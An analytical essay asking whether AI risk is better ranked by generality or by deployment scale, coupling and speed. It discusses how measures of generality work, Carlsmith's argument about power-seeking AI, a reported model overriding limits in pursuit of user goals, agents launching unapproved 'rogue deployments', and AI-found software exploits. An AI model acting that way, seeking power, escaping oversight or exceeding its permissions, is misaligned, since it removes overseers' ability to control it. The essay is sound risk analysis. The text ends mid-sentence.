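# Is generality the right axis for ranking AI risk?

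## What generality, scale, coupling and speed mean

Generality is the range of tasks that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do competently, including tasks nobody built it for. People who study catastrophic risk from AI mostly prioritize highly general systems. A rival approach ranks systems by how they are deployed, using scale (how many people a system affects), coupling (how directly its errors spread) and speed (how quickly it acts). Regulators, companies and researchers have limited time, so the choice of approach affects which systems they examine first.

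Generality may not be enough to rank AI risk. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes it as "Superhuman Narrow AI". At worst, a mistake by Stockfish loses a game. In Australia, a government formula that spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight produced false welfare debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Neither system is general, so generality cannot separate them, and a ranking by skill would wrongly place Stockfish above the formula in risk.

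### Generality, capability and autonomy

A narrow system is an automated system built for one task or a small family of tasks, whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules. The chess engine and the debt formula are both narrow. A general-purpose system is one that people can use for many unrelated tasks. An example is a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text.

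Capability is how well a system performs a given task, while generality is how many tasks it can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives floating-point arithmetic as an example of a very narrow domain in which computers have long outperformed people. Calculators have become faster at arithmetic over the decades without becoming more general.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. It also varies independently of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including these two. Waymo's driverless car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, because it steers itself through traffic but does nothing except drive. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

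Some writers who want the strictest limits on general systems accept this separation. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that we should not build AI with all three. Morris and colleagues add that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it, so a designer can give a very capable system a small role.

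### How researchers have measured generality

The most ambitious measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the system being tested, and μ is one environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward is finite. V is the reward the system can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has about a millionth of that weight.

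Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. Success at chess has little weight because the rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on any other task. Legg and Hutter show that it ranks below a trivial learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one.

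They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. The score can only be approximated, because no program can compute K exactly. The weighting also makes the score less useful for studying risk. A hospital or a power grid takes a very long program to describe, so competence there hardly affects the score, however much people depend on these systems.

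The formula also combines breadth and skill into a single number. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* by looking at how a system's success varies with task difficulty. On their account, a system that succeeds at every task up to a modest difficulty and at none beyond it is general but not very capable.

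Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scoring skill because a developer can produce it at almost any task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has already met.

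*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns this idea into a score by placing a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and counting the actions it needs to complete each level on first exposure. The score for a level is the square of the system's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks. Results depend heavily on the version of the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that frontier models score above 96% on the original 2019 puzzles and 13% on the third version.

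Morris and colleagues use a simpler method, a grid with two columns, "narrow" and "general". Its rows run from "No AI" and "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman". In the narrow column, calculator software is in the "No AI" row and simple rule-based systems are in the "Emerging" row. The debt formula would belong in one of those two cells, at the opposite end of the column from Stockfish. The grid doesn't specify which tasks count towards generality or how many of them a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think two columns are too few, and propose a scale that runs from mastery of one task (AlphaGo, which plays Go) to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

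The most practical of these methods comes from *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It measures four mental abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model labels each of more than 16,000 test questions with the amount of each ability it demands. The score of the model being tested for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other abilities from distorting that score, the method discards any question that demands more of another ability than of the one being tested. The evaluator then averages the four scores or counts how many reach a chosen threshold.

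The position of the bar matters far more than the type of average. Of the fifteen models in the study, eight average at least 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only one reaches 4.5. GPT-4o, at 3.90, just misses the 4.0 bar, although the study's text gives it as an example of a model that this bar should catch. A much smaller 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clears it at 4.13.

| Measure | What it scores | Over which tasks | A chess engine's result |
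|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward | Every computable environment, simple ones weighted most | Very low |
| Chollet | Efficiency in gaining new skills | Tasks within human experience, new to system and developer | High skill, no generality |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance against skilled adults | Non-physical tasks, list left open | Superhuman but narrow |
| Burden and colleagues | Level of demand met half the time | Questions that draw on four abilities | Excluded, since it cannot take flexible instructions |

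The deepest disagreement is over the range of tasks. Legg and Hutter want a measure that does not favour human concerns. Chollet considers that goal unsound because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding short routes between points on a map, but do worse than a crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also doubt that humans are truly general, and conclude that AI developers should aim for specialisation instead.

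The measures also differ in how they treat learning. A language model trained on most of the written record may do well on a broad set of questions but poorly on Chollet's criterion, which discounts whatever the training data supplied. Even measures based on the same theory can differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from the same psychological theory of human abilities as the Joint Research Centre study, but its standard is a well-educated adult's full profile across ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero in one area. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that such conflicts are unavoidable, because there are countless possible goals and environments and any scheme for weighting them into one number is arbitrary.

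These disputes affect how language models rank against each other. Stockfish and the debt formula are narrow by every measure, so generality doesn't explain why the debt formula is harmful and Stockfish is not.

### Scale, coupling and speed

Deployment scale is the number of people, decisions or machines that one system or one shared model affects. EU texts use "reach" for the number of users. Coupling is how directly a failure in one part spreads to others and how little slack there is to stop it. Speed is how fast a system acts compared with the time people need to notice an error and intervene.

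Scale, coupling and speed depend on where and how somebody installs a system. Suppose two offices use the same flawed language model to decide housing benefit claims, so its generality and capability are identical in both. In one office, a clerk reads every decision, approves 40 a day and spots the flaw by evening, so at most 40 claims go wrong. The other office lets the model issue 10,000 decisions an hour, and nobody checks them until complaints arrive two days later. By then, up to 480,000 claims are wrong. If that office has also linked the model to its payment system, rents go unpaid before anyone has read a complaint.

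Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about what they call efficacy, a system's power to affect its surroundings. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that executes them. They warn that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools, and they name speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions to their scheme. Morris and colleagues' grid doesn't capture such differences, because they deliberately rate what a system could do, regardless of whether anyone has deployed it. They do say that the interface, task, scenario and user substantially affect risk.

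Burden and colleagues point out that generality depends on the deployment as well as the model, since a web search tool or a calculator lets a model do tasks it could not do before. Generality can also increase scale, because a model that is useful for many things is likely to be used in many places. People who compare general with narrow systems without accounting for how widely each is used may therefore attribute harm to generality when it came from scale.

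Correlated failure is the same error occurring in many places at once because they share a model, data or a design. Unlike coupling, it doesn't require anything to pass from one place to another. A thousand unconnected hospitals would all misread the same kind of scan if they used the same faulty program.

None of these properties does damage unless the system controls or enables something that can, such as missiles, aircraft or pathogens. Hazard is the damage those things could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo 1 out of 5 for efficacy, because it acts only inside a simulated game, and the driverless car 4. Stockfish poses little risk mostly because its hazard is low. A million people could run it at once, at enormous speed, and the hazard would still be a lost game. Scale, coupling and speed multiply a hazard, so a test of whether they predict harm better than generality does has to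 hold the hazard roughly constant.

### What a ranking is for

People who rank systems by risk may want to predict how often harm occurs, how much harm to expect in total, or how bad the worst case could be. These measures can produce conflicting rankings, as they might for two hypothetical systems, a payroll program that sometimes underpays staff and a controller that opens the gates of a large dam.

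| | Payroll program | Dam controller |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| People harmed per event | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number harmed per year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst single event | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The payroll program ranks first on frequency and has twice the expected harm of the dam controller, which ranks first on the worst case. If the controller failed once in 400 years instead of once in 1,000, its expected harm would rise to 2,500 people a year and exceed the payroll program's. The frequency ranking and the worst case would stay the same.

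Ten years without an accident have a probability of about 99% at the lower failure rate and 97.5% at the higher one, so a decade of safe operation would give almost no evidence about which rate is correct. A ranking by expected harm can therefore depend on a number that nobody can measure. The payroll program's failure rate can be measured because the program produces a hundred events a year to count.

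The table also weights every harmed person equally, even though the harms differ in reversibility, meaning how fully and how soon they can be undone once noticed. An employer can repay missing wages within the month, but a death by drowning is permanent. Someone who gives irreversible harm extra weight will rank the dam controller first on expected harm even at the lower failure rate.

Work on catastrophic risk mostly concerns the worst case. A catastrophe is harm so large that a society could not readily recover, and an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. By definition there is no record of existential catastrophes, so the case for expecting one has to rest on a threat model, which is a stated account of which systems could cause which harm, by what route, and under what conditions. For the dam, a threat model might specify a faulty water-level sensor, gates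 that open without an operator's approval, and a city too close downstream to evacuate. An engineer can check each of those conditions without waiting for the dam to fail.

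## Why general systems are thought to be the most dangerous

Most work on catastrophic AI risk relies on a threat model in which a highly general system escapes human control or gives people destructive abilities they would otherwise lack. Four claims support this model. A general system can find many routes to a goal and switch to another when one fails. Broad training produces dangerous abilities that developers did not intend. General systems can help develop their successors faster. And a capable system that pursues goals has reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. Some narrow systems also fit parts of this description, so the case for ranking by generality depends on how far each claim requires a system to be general.

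### Two versions of the argument

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expect companies to build "generalist" systems that act on their own and match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Developers could unintentionally give such a system a bad goal, because the reward signal in training captures only part of what they want and the training data never covers every situation the system will meet. With enough skill, the system could then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself onto servers around the world. It might not need to do any of this if competition pushes companies and governments to hand over control willingly.

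The paper's policy advice in effect ranks AI systems, recommending the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful ones and asking regulators to spare small, predictable models. It predicts that the most powerful systems will have the most hazardous and unpredictable abilities. It mentions systems that play strategy games or predict how proteins fold only as evidence that AI can surpass people.

Aguirre warns against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and uses AGI (usually short for artificial general intelligence) to stand for those three words. Aguirre considers a system that lacks any one of them a tool, which people can govern much as they govern other powerful technologies. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only humans combined all three at a high level.

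Generality makes a system harder to predict. Nobody can foresee every move of a top chess program, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but everyone knows it will keep playing chess. Aguirre argues that people cannot reliably predict even which domains a general-purpose model will work in or what sorts of things it will do. A safety inspector can list what might go wrong with a narrow system by looking at what it controls, but the list for a general system has no obvious end.

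The three-part test leaves out some systems that could be dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a system highly skilled at hacking into new computers and copying itself. It would have plenty of autonomy and skill but little generality, so it would fall outside the overlap of the three properties, where Aguirre sees the worst danger. Aguirre would still have regulators oversee specialised systems in proportion to their risk, which requires another way of ranking them.

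### Many routes to one goal

A system that can only trade shares cannot make money if the exchange suspends its account. A general agent in the same position could write software for pay, talk someone into lending it money or, if it were good at hacking, steal.

A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose a system has n routes to a goal, each works with probability p, and the routes succeed or fail independently. The probability that at least one works is

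$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each route independently has a 5% chance of working, a system with one route succeeds 5% of the time and a system with twenty succeeds 64% of the time.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts cost the system nothing. Now suppose that people catch each failed attempt with probability q, and that they shut the system down when they do. However many routes it has, its chance of success cannot exceed

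$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

With p still at 5% and q at 50%, the limit is 9.5%. Twenty routes make the system about thirteen times as likely to succeed when nobody is watching, but less than twice as likely when people catch half of its failures. Breadth therefore adds the most danger where people are slow to notice errors or cannot halt the system, and those conditions depend on speed and autonomy. One safeguard, such as cutting off internet access, can also close many routes at once.

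A single good route can be enough. The researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a drug-design system whose goal is to reduce human mortality fifty years from now. The fewer people are alive then, the fewer can die, so a drug that kills or sterilises people well before then would serve the goal. The system's knowledge covers only biology and epidemiology. Its drugs must also get past the regulator, which its developers have encoded as a requirement that patients take the drug for a few years, during which nobody dies and some people's health improves. A drug whose harmful effects begin after those years would satisfy every condition.

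People would still have to manufacture and prescribe the drug, and any of them could ask what it does after ten years. A system with no model of human minds could not plan a deception, but Armstrong argues that it would not need to. It could truthfully predict a large fall in mortality, and nobody might realise that deaths would fall because so few people were left to die. Armstrong accepts that a general system would be more threatening, since it could plan for human countermeasures. Of the four claims, the one about many routes depends most directly on breadth, which matters most once people start to resist.

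### Abilities that nobody aimed for

A language model learns by predicting text, and people produced that text while doing many different tasks. Aguirre explains that the model has to learn to do those tasks to some extent to predict the text well. GPT-4 acquired many abilities this way that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Bengio and colleagues add that developers often discover such abilities only after release. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or some extra training may bring it out.

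Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a detailed test case. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Anthropic's own researchers. One tested whether models could turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make software do something it should prevent. The earlier Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more.

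The researchers also ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

To look for unknown flaws, they put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and test its own hypotheses. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

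Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and point out that the same improvements make the model better at repairing software.

Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), confirms part of the leap. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was about three months ahead of that trend.

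The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more simply because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms on curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

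The Firefox result is good evidence that a model can develop a dangerous skill without anyone intending it, although outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the training. It is weaker evidence that breadth was the cause. Exploits are code, so a model trained almost entirely on code might have gained the same skill. Testing this would require giving such a model a similar amount of training.

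Another test would be to remove cyberattack material from a general model's training and see how much hacking skill remains. Suppose the model's predecessor scored 30% on a hacking test, and the model scored 90% with the material and 80% without it. The gain over the predecessor would fall from 60 points to 50, so about 83% of the improvement would remain.

That result would suggest that most of the skill came from something other than the attack material, as Anthropic's explanation implies, although the filter might also have missed some of that material. The removal would still have doubled the model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, which would matter to an attacker who needs several steps in a row to work. A developer who could reduce a specific hazard this way would not have to give up generality, so two equally general models could pose different risks. But if the developer publishes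 the model's weights, other people can train the missing skill back in.

A broader objection is that narrow expertise is enough to cause a disaster. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that a malicious expert could develop a novel bioweapon with a model powerful only in biology. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, likewise calls the question of whether Mythos is AGI a "red herring", since AI can do harm without being AGI.

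Both are right about AGI, but AGI requires far more than generality. Mythos Preview falls short of most definitions of AGI but is still a general-purpose system, so its hacking record cannot show that a narrow system would have done as well.

Generality also affects who can use a dangerous skill. One evening, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a working exploit. A specialised tool that needs expert input, as many biological design tools do, would have been much less useful to them. The damage from a given exploit or pathogen doesn't depend on how general the system behind it was, but a general system can let many more people obtain the exploit.

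### Help with building successors

A system that speeds up AI research deserves extra attention because its risks include those of the systems it helps to create, and people have less time to find problems in each new system. Aguirre describes several feedback loops that run at different speeds. Success with AI attracts investment in chips and data centres over years, AI systems generate training data for their successors over months, and they write their own software tools in days or weeks.

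Measuring how much AI speeds up research has proved difficult. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's case about automated research lacked adequate support. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people rarely give calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

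Anecdotes were not much more reliable. When Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, some said it had made major research contributions independently. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's follow-up, which found that the contributions were real but "smaller or differently shaped" than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

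Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI developers increasingly use AI assistants to automate programming, data collection and chip design. Advances in AI can therefore speed up further AI research, but the growing use of assistants does not show by how much.

It also does not show that the help has to come from a general system. AI research is one field, and much of it is programming. A system that was excellent at machine-learning engineering but useless at biology or persuasion could plausibly supply much of any acceleration. A ranking by breadth would put that system near the bottom, even though it might build a very general successor.

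A defender of generality can reply that research is itself broad. Researchers read papers, invent hypotheses, interpret confusing results and decide which projects to drop, and an AI that could only program would leave all of that to people. Anthropic's follow-up on Mythos Preview gives this reply some support, since in some cases a person had chosen the approach and the model had only carried it out. This claim requires only breadth within AI research, which is much less than most definitions of AGI require.

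### Reasons to gain power

The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist clean-up. Carlsmith argues that a system that sought power would be different, because it would work against the people trying to stop it. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, and they might not get the same chances to learn from a system that became harder to stop after each mistake.

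The argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The second is planning, which means pursuing objectives by using a model of the world to choose actions. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if someone tried to switch it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

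Carlsmith then argues in six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
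5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps in the chain would hold at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His original estimate for the first step was 65%, which implies a probability of about 8% that the other five would all hold if the first did.

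According to the instrumental convergence hypothesis, if a strategically aware system plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, some of its best plans will usually involve gaining power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the objective all help the system achieve it.

OpenAI saw a rudimentary version in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. It rewarded one team of AI agents for staying out of sight and the other for seeing them, and rewarded neither for handling objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with movable blocks. When the seekers started using ramps to get over the barricades, the hiders learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning these agents did.

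One objection is that people make strategic plans all the time, and most of them never try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable system would need little effort to gain many kinds of power.

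Another objection is that developers could train systems never to consider plans of this sort. Carlsmith accepts that this might work and regards it as an open empirical question, though the system would have to keep overlooking options it was quite capable of recognising. He also lists this as one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Recent models give partial evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model in the same family, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggests it recognises at the time that they are transgressive. This shows that a general model can override limits to pursue a goal. It falls short of seeking power, since the goals belonged to users and Anthropic describes no attempt to keep control of anything.

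Writers disagree about whether this claim needs generality. Transformer insists that narrow systems are dangerous, but accepts that loss of control relies on AGI. Carlsmith deliberately required less, and a single powerful skill can satisfy the condition of advanced capability. Strategic awareness is harder to meet, because a system has to know something about computers, institutions and how people react to see how it could avoid a shutdown. This requires broad knowledge, while the usual measures of generality count the tasks a system can do well.

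For the power-seeking argument, what a system knows about the world matters more than how many benchmarks it passes. A language model competent at only one job could still have learned from its training text how companies run their servers and who has the authority to switch them off. Carlsmith doubts that developers who train on huge amounts of internet text can keep such knowledge out of their models. AlphaGo, by contrast, could become far stronger at Go without acquiring any of it.

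### How much of the danger is autonomy

Much of the evidence that general systems are dangerous comes from systems that also act on their own. Bengio and colleagues mention that GPT-4 was not autonomous, but that people quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. These adaptations increased the model's ability to act without making it more general. Anthropic lists autonomy among the causes of Mythos Preview's hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when staff explicitly directed it to and gave it network access.

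Computer worms suggest that an autonomous system can do a lot without being general. A worm is a small program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms have been spreading and avoiding detection for decades, but they can do little else. A worm usually repeats the methods its author gave it, so engineers can block it once they have found the security hole it uses. A general agent could look for another hole. A thermostat also runs for years without anyone's approval, and it harms nobody because it can only control the temperature. Autonomy becomes more dangerous as the range of things a system can do unsupervised grows. Generality and autonomy therefore multiply each other's effects, and it makes little sense to attribute the whole risk to either one.

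A developer largely settles a model's generality in training. The people who deploy it decide later how much autonomy it has, meaning how far it may act without approval, and they can change that decision. An official who assesses a model before release can measure its generality but can only guess how much autonomy customers will give it. Generality is a reasonable warning sign at that stage, but autonomy is more informative after deployment.

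That division depends on people continuing to control how much autonomy a system has. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. An approval rule offers little protection against agents that can launch copies of themselves without approval.

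### Many narrow services instead

Even if general agents are the most dangerous kind of AI, perhaps nobody needs to build them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of specialised services, each with a bounded task, could provide the benefits people expect from AGI. The collection as a whole would have general ability, but no single agent would need it. If Drexler is right, the argument from power-seeking is much weaker at the second of Carlsmith's steps, which concerns incentives.

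Carlsmith sees considerable advantages in specialisation. A system that is good at one kind of scientific research but has no skill in hacking, persuasion or military strategy would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised products are also often better. For example, the best dedicated camera is better than the camera in a phone.

Carlsmith uses the phone to explain why buyers may prefer general systems, since one device is cheaper and easier to carry than five. Similarly, a factory owner doesn't want to replace every robot when the product changes, and an executive would rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, travel and scheduling. Training costs may also favor general systems. There are few examples to learn from for a task such as designing a good railway system, so the cheapest approach may be to train a general model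 first and then adapt it.

Developers have mostly taken that approach since Drexler wrote. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, for the specialised job of finding flaws in critical software. A service that looks narrow to a customer may run on a general model. Thousands of such services could share one model and its errors.

Separate services can also combine to form a general agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its long-term strategy with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and the last breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. No single system pursues earnings for the company, but the combination does, and it plans with strategic awareness.

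A chain of separate services has an advantage over a single agent because people can check what passes from one service to the next. As the services get faster, those people become the slowest step, and the company running the chain has a reason to remove them. The risk then depends less on how general any one service is than on how directly its output triggers the next and whether anyone still has time to intervene.

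## What accident theory says about scale, coupling and speed

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of industrial accidents around similar conditions. He began work on it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in 1984. The theory has no measure of how many different things a system can do. Its most dangerous category includes nuclear plants, which do one thing, but not universities, which do hundreds.

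### Normal accidents

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so engineers add alarms, backups and buffers. Occasionally, two or more small failures still interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no operator can understand at the time. If failures also spread quickly from part to part, they can bring down the whole system. Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

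Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

Perrow described systems along two dimensions, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is high when parts sit close together, share components and feed back on one another, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. Systems with low interactive complexity are linear, and their failures follow sequences people expect. Coupling is tight when a process cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, only one method works and there is little spare equipment or staff.

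| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure but may be unable to stop it. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Faults at different points on an assembly line do not interact in unexpected ways. In a nuclear plant, operators may face a failure they do not understand and have no time to work it out.

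Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, partly because each safeguard adds new parts that can interact. He also doubted that an organisation could manage both properties. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators closest to a small, odd failure. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

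Perrow's idea of coupling already includes time pressure. The first feature on his list for tight coupling is that delays are impossible, and AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of his book, defines tight coupling by processes that are "intrinsically time-dependent". A ranking that scored coupling and speed separately would therefore partly count the same thing twice. Still, a system can have one without the other. An error in a national tax table passes directly into every payslip, but only once a month, while a spam filter acts in milliseconds but its mistakes stay in one mailbox.

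### From reactors to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications, including narrow ones, may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators often cannot see how a trained model reaches its outputs, so they may not recognise a near miss. Ordinary software also has hidden faults, which past estimates put at an average of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code. Networked systems act faster than people can respond, and automatic safety features may encourage people to trust a system too much.

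Maas expected the worst problems where systems compete, because slowing down means losing. Opposing military systems might escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. He made an exception for software that advises on prison sentences. Such software may be biased, but courts act on its output slowly enough for people to find errors.

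Slowness helps only if someone uses the time to check for errors, which weakens that exception. Australia's debt formula also worked through a bureaucracy, and the false debts still reached people. Loose coupling can prevent a cascade but still let the same mistake recur.

Generality matters indirectly in this account, because general-purpose models are harder to predict and so probably create more unexpected interactions than programs built for one task. But a narrow neural network can be just as hard to inspect, and engineers can connect it just as tightly to other systems.

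Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider range of safety research in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy. They argue that a model's high test scores cannot establish that the system around it is safe, because accidents can happen when every component works as intended. They also reject framing the problem as existential risk from hypothetical future AI, because they think this draws attention away from how real systems fail.

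Unlike Perrow, they think people usually knew about the risks before a disaster and failed to act because of money, deadlines or fear of reporting bad news. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, it sold bonds at a loss and then collapsed.

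In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) used the Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of the unpredictable cascades that complex, tightly coupled systems produce. The plant's operator later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) then said that Fukushima, Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents. He wrote that bad management had caused these disasters, although complexity and coupling had "aided" them.

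The worst industrial disasters are therefore poor evidence that accidents are inevitable even when everyone tries hard to avoid them. They better support the weaker claim that tight coupling makes negligence more harmful. That claim would still justify using coupling to rank systems, but the ranking would also have to account for who runs them.

### Why shared errors do not average out

Perrow's theory mostly concerns failures that spread. Correlated failures need no spreading, and a standard result in statistics shows how much they matter.

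Suppose 100 benefit offices each pay 10,000 people, and each office's program gets all of its weekly payments wrong by the same amount. That amount varies between offices around an average of zero, with a standard deviation σ of £10. If ρ is the correlation between any two offices' errors, the variance of the average error across N offices is

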